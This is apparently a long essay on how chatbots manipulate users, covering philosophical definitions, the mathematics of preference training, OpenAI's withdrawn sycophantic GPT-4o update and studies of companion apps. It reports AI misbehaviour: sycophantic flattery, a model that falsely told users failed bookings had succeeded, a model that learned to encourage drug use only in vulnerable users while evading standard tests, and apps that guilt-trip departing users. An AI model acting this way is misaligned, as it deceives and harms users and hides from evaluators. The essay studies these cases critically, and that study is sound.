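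Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom than most. The company must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally be able to choose a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

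This structure makes it easier for the directors to turn down advertising revenue, but it does not require them to. They must weigh users' interests against others, which is a weaker requirement than putting users first. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives users no right to sue if the directors get the balance wrong. The company's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If its directors decided that they needed advertising to pay for that work, they could argue that running ads would benefit humanity even if it did not benefit the person who can't sleep.

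## Where helping ends and manipulation begins

Anderson and colleagues want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation, which first requires deciding what counts as manipulation. Roughly, it is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons and leaves the decision to them, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Much of what a chatbot does when it anticipates what users want falls between persuasion and coercion, and philosophers disagree about how much of that is manipulation.

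Suppose a user who asked their chatbot last month for help saving money asks it for dinner ideas at 10:30 one night. The chatbot has stored both the savings goal and the $24 noodle order the user usually places at that hour. It could suggest a $4 recipe, the usual order, or the usual order with the comment "you've earned it". Many people would be happy with the recipe and slightly uneasy about the last reply, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with adding a friendly comment.

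### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such weaknesses could include tiredness or a habit of accepting whatever option comes first. Under this definition, an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own decision.

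This definition fits Chaudhary and Penn's tired filmgoer, who sees the suggestion but doesn't know why it came at that moment or that someone paid for it. People can't allow for an influence they don't know about, which may be why they feel tricked when they find out, even if they enjoyed the film.

Some manipulation works even when the target notices it. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The daughter may see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In one of Klenk's own examples, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches 30. She recognises the targeting and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt whether she should remain childless.

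Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to their pride, the pitch no longer counts as manipulation. Policymakers who accepted the definition might concentrate on educating users instead of restraining companies. Defenders can reply that the pitch was still an attempt at manipulation, and that the daughter gave in to a bad reason she was free to reject. The second reply is less convincing for a product people use every day, because someone who can resist guilt once may not resist it every evening.

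### Careless influence

Klenk therefore looks at the influencer instead of the target. On this account, a person acts manipulatively if they use a method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for doing so to the target. Manipulators may even know that good reasons exist, but they would have used the same method whether or not it revealed them.

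That covers the father and the baby ads, and it also applies to how companies design apps. Klenk discusses Headspace, a meditation app that sends users reminders to be mindful. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why a pause would do them good, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase engagement. Nobody outside the company could tell the difference by reading the reminders.

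This definition of manipulation is very broad. Many sellers don't care whether customers see good reasons for a purchase as long as they buy, and Klenk accepts that much everyday commerce therefore counts as manipulative. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that parents often have to use it with small children.

A harder case is a shop that tests a flattering advertisement against an accurate price comparison and keeps the comparison only because it sells more. Customers get the information they need, yet by Klenk's definition the shop has acted manipulatively. One could reply that customers can't rely on such a shop, because it will switch to flattery as soon as flattery sells better. Lange's argument about the trustee rests on the same point.

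### Bypassing reason

Another common idea is that manipulation produces behaviour without engaging a person's reasoning at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes the popular idea of subliminal advertising as a clear case. If a message flashed too quickly to notice could make people buy a drink, they would buy it without considering whether they were thirsty. The entry adds that the power of such techniques is almost certainly exaggerated.

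Taken literally, this definition excludes most ordinary manipulation. A salesman who exaggerates a product's advantages relies on the customer's reasoning, because the customer has to draw a conclusion from the claims. But widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad. It would include graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, and even dressing up for a date, since one evening's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is usually like.

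Some philosophers keep the link with reason but describe it differently. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit their targets' ability to reason, so that the targets fail to respond properly to the reasons they have. Robert Noggle argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. These can be false beliefs, inappropriate feelings, or failures of will, in which people do what they judge to be the worse option. The last of these seems to fit a late-night takeaway well, although philosophers dispute whether pressure generally works by weakening people's will.

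### Wants that a person endorses

These accounts focus more on how people are influenced than on which of their wants the influence serves. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires to do something, such as order noodles, from second-order desires about one's own desires, such as wishing that noodles were less tempting. Frankfurt thought that only human beings evaluate their own desires in this way.

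Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take a drug, but also wants to abstain and wants the desire to abstain to win. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought such a person could meaningfully say that what moved them was "a force other than his own". He contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins.

A record of people's choices can conceal a kind of exploitation. If a betting company sends free bets to someone who is trying to quit gambling, their clicks will show that they wanted the bets. But the offer also strengthens a desire that they would like to lose.

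But endorsement can itself result from influence. Critics asked whether a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to endorse it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt eventually replied that it is enough for people to be satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) objects that how they became satisfied also matters. After months of suggestions, a keen cook may happily order takeaway instead and feel no resistance. Most of the people who sent the altered letter in Yang's experiment later said they wanted what was in it, but that didn't entitle the assistant to change it.

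People can also be divided about what they endorse. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister starts from the experience of deliberately eating a Twinkie snack cake and argues that two distinct forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy. Someone might sincerely judge that noodles are worth $24 tonight and still dislike being a person who orders them.

### Four tests for a suggestion

Some philosophers doubt that any definition can fit every case. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree, in which features such as exploiting weaknesses make an influence a more or less typical example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes it matters less to agree on a definition than to identify the feature that people object to and ask whether it is really a problem. The accounts above suggest four questions to ask about any particular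 suggestion:

- Would it still work if the chatbot explained why it was making this suggestion now?
- Does it draw the user's attention to reasons that bear on the decision?
- Would the user, thinking it over later, be glad that it had influenced them?
- Can the user refuse it without effort, embarrassment or being asked again?

The question about refusal comes from philosophers who regard some manipulation as a form of pressure. In one of their examples, a patient takes a drug they aren't convinced they need because the doctor would be upset if they refused. The patient could say no, but it would be awkward. A "no thanks" button doesn't guarantee that refusing is easy, either. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, argue that people should be able to discount, limit or reverse a commercial influence, and point out that people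 can't discount an influence they can't perceive.

It is also hard to say how much a chatbot would have to disclose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how developers trained it, or even that it is operating. It is unclear which of these matter. For a dinner suggestion, the most useful thing to disclose is probably why the chatbot chose it over the alternatives.

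*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. It tests by experiment whether an interface that discloses the manipulation can counteract it, measuring how far a conversation shifts people's beliefs.

### The late-night order

The table applies the four tests to the three replies. The answers are judgements, and facts about the user that the example leaves out could change them.

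| Test | $4 recipe | Usual $24 order | Usual order with "you've earned it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works if explained | Yes | Probably, unless a commission decided the choice | Less likely |
| Rests on reasons | Yes, cost and the savings goal | Partly, taste and convenience but not the goal | The added words give no reason by themselves |
| Endorsed later | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain, and the words may affect the answer |
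| Easy to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, but less so if repeated |

The recipe does best, but it is not always the most helpful reply. Someone may be too tired to cook after a twelve-hour shift, and asking the chatbot last month for help with saving didn't give it permission to overrule them tonight. If the user asks for noodles and gets another recipe, the chatbot makes the error that Yang studied.

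The chatbot could also promote the recipe manipulatively, by adding that another takeaway would prove the user was never serious about saving. This would serve the user's own goal, but by making them feel guilty. The encyclopedia gives a more serious example, in which someone manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified on balance, but it would still have been better to support her another way. A good goal therefore isn't enough to make a method acceptable.

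The three views of anticipation differ most clearly over the usual order. Those who see anticipation as good service would stress that the user has chosen these noodles many times and can easily refuse them. Critics would ask what a full explanation would reveal. "You often order this at about this time" probably wouldn't put the user off, but "the restaurant pays us 4%" might.

Klenk asks whether the company cared if the suggestion showed the user the relevant reasons, and supporters of a duty of loyalty would ask something similar. The user had asked for help with saving, so a reply that leaves out that goal falls short even if no restaurant paid for it. The chatbot could mention that cooking would save $20, then leave the choice to the user.

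Most of the accounts give a reason to object to "You've earned it", but the reasons differ. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation if the company chose the words because tired people give in to them and the user didn't realise this. Their definition would not apply if the user recognised the flattery for what it was. Klenk's would still apply, provided that nobody cared whether the words gave the user a reason to order. The phrase doesn't literally bypass reasoning, because the user has to understand it and accept it as an excuse. Noggle could count it as manipulation if it led the user to order against their better judgement. In Frankfurt's terms, it may strengthen a desire that the user had asked the chatbot to help them resist.

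The endorsement test is least reliable for this reply because the phrase gives the user a ready-made justification. If they say the next morning that they had earned it, they may mean it or may be repeating what the chatbot told them. One remedy is to ask beforehand. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how they want to use a product in future, as well as asking afterwards whether they approve of a change. A chatbot could ask the saver at midday whether they want takeaway suggestions after ten at night. But the company would have a financial interest in the answer and could word the question to encourage a yes.

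The same phrase can be harmless. If the user had said that morning that they planned to have noodles to celebrate passing an exam, "you've earned it" would refer to the user's own reason for having them.

### Influence that nobody designed

A chatbot could produce "you've earned it" even if no one at the company had thought about tired users. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A language model might imitate manipulative behaviour in the novels and web pages it was trained on. Training might also reward the model for approval, clicks or sales, and flattery might be an effective way to get them.

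Many definitions of manipulation require intent. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Under one definition they discuss, by their co-author Henry Ashton, a system that intends a result must have had alternatives, be able to observe whether the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from the result.

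A model might write "you've earned it" because similar phrases often follow complaints about long days in its training text. It could have written something else, but it needn't foresee an order or gain anything from one. A system that is rewarded for each order and uses the phrase more often with people who respond to it comes much closer to meeting all four conditions. Researchers could investigate this by changing the system's environment so that the phrase no longer produces orders. If the system then stopped using the phrase, that would suggest it had been using it to get orders.

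Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in the definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and a language model's aims are hard to read from its internal workings. But if intent isn't required, a system that randomly tried a covert and harmful message once could count as manipulative, which seems too broad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible answers to whether a system can manipulate people without intending to. One could drop the requirement of intent, conclude that such systems don't manipulate anyone, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) likewise considers basing a system's intention on its designer's, or asking whether the harm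 was foreseeable, as in negligence cases.

Manipulation by commercial chatbots seems best attributed to careless designers. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, and that they may not be aware of this aim. A company that tests fifty late-night messages and keeps the one that produces the most orders clearly has an aim. If it never checks why that message worked best, it is also reckless about the method. A company that would deserve blame for choosing the words itself should still be blamed when it lets software choose them.

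In 2021 Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. Today's chatbots can discuss the case for and against ordering a takeaway at length, which weakens that argument. But a system that can give good reasons may still choose its words for their effect on sales. After the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, developers can hardly call it unforeseeable if a system rewarded for orders learns to exploit tired people.

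## Whether training on users' approval teaches chatbots to exploit them

Preference training rewards chatbots for responses people approve of, and people often approve of being told that they are right. In April 2025, this helped to produce a version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Critics see this as a natural result of training on approval, while OpenAI attributes it to a mistake in how it balanced several training signals. The mathematics of preference training partly supports both views.

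### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with an obvious flaw. One possible answer praises the plan, and another points out the flaw. If people who compare the two pick the praise 60% of the time, the standard reward model has to score it higher by

Δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Here Δ is the gap between the two scores and ln is the natural logarithm. The gap depends only on how many people chose each answer, not on whether the plan is good.

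Training then balances high scores against the penalty for moving away from the original model. If it reaches the best possible balance, the result is

s / (1 − s) = s₀ / (1 − s₀) × e^(Δ / w)

In this formula, s₀ is the share of flattering answers before training, s is the share afterwards, and e is about 2.718. The penalty weight, w, sets how heavily the company penalizes the model for changing, so a smaller w allows a bigger change. If the original model gave each answer half the time and w is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise from 1 to about 58, so 98% of answers flatter the user. Moving from an even split to constant flattery would raise the average score by 0.20 and add a penalty of only 0.07, so the penalty does little to prevent the shift.

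The table shows the share of flattering answers after training, always starting from an even split.

| Comparisons that flattery wins | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model flatters as often as people preferred flattery. With a weight of 0.1, training works more like a majority vote, and the 40% of people who wanted to hear about the flaw almost never do. In the top row, the same process favours honesty. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. A model that originally praised flawed plans only 1% of the time would end up doing so 37% of the time.

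Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.) They show that light training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. With stronger training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average.

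To find out how often agreement scores higher than correction, researchers took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models preferred agreement for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Training on approval therefore favoured the truth more often than not, at least on questions like these, which are easier for raters to check than whether a business plan will work.

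Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training on user signals is riskier than training on paid raters' choices, since users nearly always judge answers to their own questions.

### Chai's training for engagement

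Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional figures, ran an early public experiment with user signals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on users' behavior instead of raters' opinions. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message and used the one the reward model scored highest.

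In a 30-day test, Chai gave separate groups of new users chatbots whose reward models predicted different things. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
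| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But the model that prolonged conversations most in the 30-day test raised retention least. Avoiding replies that people disliked raised retention twice as much, while hardly lengthening conversations. This supports OpenAI's view that return visits are a better sign of a product's usefulness than time spent.

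Neither measure shows whether people were better off, however, and Irvine and colleagues didn't report on that. Their stated aim was to make the chatbots entertaining enough that people would come back. This may be reasonable for a chatbot that plays a fictional character, but many people ask ChatGPT for advice.

### The rise and withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT

OpenAI used people's choices on a much larger scale to train GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Schechner and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal that staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". It used ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did hardly any better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

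OpenAI put an anonymous version of the model on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, and it did far better than expected. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose, by what one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump", according to the full article that Low reposted. Some of the appeal may have come from qualities that the internal tests missed, such as clearer writing or a better grasp of what people meant. Staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because the model had been so successful.

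Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that describes how the company chose its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Engineers built many versions and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing on April 25. The company had already trained on users' approval, and by choosing HH it selected for approval a second time, much as Krueger's team did when it kept copying the best-scoring programs.

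Users noticed almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. When another claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

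In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

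OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI said its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had felt the model was slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave favourable numbers from users more weight than its own specialists' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

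The withdrawal also left part of the problem in place, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was one of the "last couple of" updates Altman had complained were too sycophantic. The company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI says the extent to which chatbots cause such crises is unsettled. Experiments can at least measure how flattery affects ordinary users' judgement.

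### How flattery affects judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025 and included GPT-5, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to how sycophantic chatbots are now.

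The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply.

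| Effect of the flattering version | Real conflict | Imagined disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +25% | +62% and +43% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% | −28% and −21% |

People who talked to the flattering chatbot about a real conflict also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings would therefore reinforce the flattery that made users less willing to apologise. A company that judged its chatbot by retention might also reinforce it, if users returned as they said they would.

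The comparison exaggerates flattery's own effect. The other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the results measure the difference between flattery and criticism, and the effect of a balanced adviser might fall somewhere in between. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study measured only whether people intended to return, but in OpenAI's tests of HH, people did come back more often.

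One experiment also tested whether knowing the source of a reply helped people resist its influence. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling replies only as "written by AI" may therefore do little good. To discount a chatbot's praise, people would need to know that it tends to agree with them.

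### Learning whom to exploit

ChatGPT's flattery was easy to catch because so many people saw it and found it ridiculous. A model that flattered only the people who enjoyed it would attract fewer complaints. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce such a model.

Researchers trained a small Meta model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. The other two covered advice about risky choices and questions about politics.

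When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the drug use and to tell users that their failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a small share of users reward encouragement. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

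This happens because a model earns full marks only if it can tell the two groups apart. It loses points with the 2% if it gives everyone good advice, and with the 98% if it encourages everyone. Anticipating what users want depends on the same skill, and a chatbot with months of memory would have far more information about them than the short descriptions in the experiment provided.

Such behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training.

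The experiment shows that training can teach a model to single people out, but not that it has done so in any commercial chatbot. The researchers invented the users and described many of the vulnerable ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The results held without these descriptions, but real people may still give less obvious clues to their vulnerability. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, though even these are small by current standards. Training over as many as ten exchanges did not make the behaviour much worse, whereas planning further ahead did more damage in the recommender simulations. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

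### Whether counterweights work

Defenders of preference training reply that companies don't train on users' approval alone. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, and that this had made ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

The earlier arithmetic shows that this can work. Suppose experts score the honest answer about the business plan 0.5 points higher than the flattering one, while users' choices still put flattery ahead by 0.41. The company adds the two scores and keeps w at 0.1. If it counts users' choices at half weight, about 5% of answers will be flattering. The share rises to 28% at full weight and 75% at one and a half times full weight. Experts' scores can therefore keep flattery rare, but a moderate increase in the weight on users' choices can make it common again. This fits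 OpenAI's account, in which several harmless-looking changes together made the model sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction. The company would subtract just enough points from answers that agree with a user's false belief to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the business plan example, the deduction would be the full 0.41. This requires software that can reliably recognise when an answer endorses a mistake, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied. The model might also learn to exploit the software's errors. Nobody has yet shown how much of the benefit of preference training would remain after this correction.

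Users' complaints may seem to curb flattery more than they do. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of flattering answer. Nine beat honest answers 60% of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of comparisons. Training with w at 0.1 would nearly eliminate the crude kind, but 98% of answers would still be flattering. Complaints about praise for a soggy cereal cafe might therefore teach a model to flatter more skilfully.

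Williams and colleagues tried to fix their models by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting.

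The best evidence that counterweights to user feedback work in a real product comes from GPT-5. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that this feedback would not have too much influence, and it described the new model as less effusively agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By OpenAI's own measurement, changes made that month cut responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%. In July 2025, Georgetown Law had noted that OpenAI had neither published the technical details of its fixes for sycophancy nor helped outsiders verify them.

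The safer model was also less popular, and in December Altman's "code red" memo called for "better use of user signals", which he said should, for example, put the company at the top of LM Arena's rankings. According to the article that Low reposted, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now gain from it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

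A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply separately from its verdict. A friendly tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, while a flattering verdict changed both. A company could therefore offer a chatbot that sounds like a close friend but still tells people when they are wrong. However, participants also rated flattering verdicts higher, so a company that trains on ratings will get some flattery along with the warmth unless another part of the training discourages it.

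## Why people come back: usefulness, habit or pressure

Retention figures measure whether people come back to a chatbot, but not why. Someone who uses one to plan dinners may return on Sunday because last week's menus were good, because they open the app out of habit before deciding whether they need it, or because the last conversation ended on a hint they wanted to follow up. On reflection, they would probably endorse only some of these visits. Psychologists have studied such motives for decades, but mostly in other settings, so their findings may not all apply to chatbots.

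### Habit and unpredictable reward

A habit is something a person does automatically in response to a cue, after doing it many times in the same situation. Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to repeat a simple action every day for 12 weeks, such as eating fruit with lunch. Where the researchers could fit a curve to the results, the action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, with a range from 18 days to a projected 254.

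Morning briefings and scheduled tasks are well suited to forming habits because they arrive at the same time every day. The strongest evidence that digital products form habits comes from social media. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some people to use social media less for a limited period. These people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. People who received a tool for limiting their own future use also cut back. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

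That figure can't be applied directly to chatbots, which have no endless feed and which people often open with a task in mind. People can also be glad to have a habit. Someone who plans dinner every Sunday without having to remind themselves may have wanted that routine.

Critics often compare technology companies' products to slot machines. The comparison goes back to experiments that Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner published in 1957, in which pigeons pecked fastest and most steadily when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks. Chatbots are also somewhat unpredictable because the software picks each word partly at random. The same request can produce a dull answer or a delightful one, and many apps let users ask for another try. Unprompted messages from an always-on agent vary even more in how much they are worth reading.

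The comparison with slot machines, however, is mostly an analogy, not an explanation of why people return to chatbots. A chatbot doesn't lose its appeal by always giving a good answer, as a slot machine would if it paid out every time. Chai's 30-day test is also slight evidence against the comparison, since retention rose most where the chatbot had learned to disappoint people less.

### Treating software as company

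People respond socially to software that uses language, even when they know what it is. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) traces this to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by repeating people's keywords back to them or asking generic questions, yet people credited it with thoughts and feelings.

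The laboratory evidence that people treat computers socially is well known but mixed. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating, as if being polite to it. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with a desktop computer in 2023, the effect was gone. Heyselaar suggested that it may occur only with technology that is still new. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation, so the effect may be strong now and weaken as people get used to them.

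Chat design encourages the social response with first-person language, a name, a voice and text that appears at about typing speed. Roine and colleagues add that chatbots keep a conversation going by affirming whatever role the user brings. They compare this to improvised theatre, where actors accept and build on a partner's ideas, though chatbots mostly agree instead of also creating tension as good improvisers do.

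Roine and colleagues discuss a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After Roose asked about its feelings and hidden wishes, the chatbot declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to sounding like a search engine. Roine and colleagues read such transcripts closely, as literary scholars read novels, but they measured nothing and chose extreme cases. Their claim that chatbots learned to behave this way because companies pursued engagement is an interpretation they did not test.

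People also become attached by confiding in someone, which can be pleasant in itself. Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell found in 2012 that people would give up small sums of money to talk about themselves. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 people discussed their feelings with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, and they benefited about equally either way. A chatbot can invite people to confide at any hour and, if it has memory, bring up their confidences again weeks later. A trial by OpenAI and MIT examined whether confiding in a chatbot also makes people dependent on it, and the result was surprising.

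### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

An unfinished task or unanswered question can also bring people back, or keep them from leaving. In the 1920s the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. A 2025 meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier found no general memory advantage for interrupted tasks, but did find that people tend to resume them. The economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from noticing a gap between what one knows and what one would like to know, and a chatbot can create such a gap with one sentence.

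In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and sorted the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

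| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none and sold no premium extras at the time. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had openly trained reward models to prolong conversations. The audit can't show whether these replies came from instructions the designers wrote, from training or from the models imitating fiction. On some apps the researchers talked to popular invented characters, and people who choose a possessive boyfriend may expect clingy replies.

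De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then telling them to send a goodbye. The companion answered with a randomly chosen type of reply, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

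| Companion's reply | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
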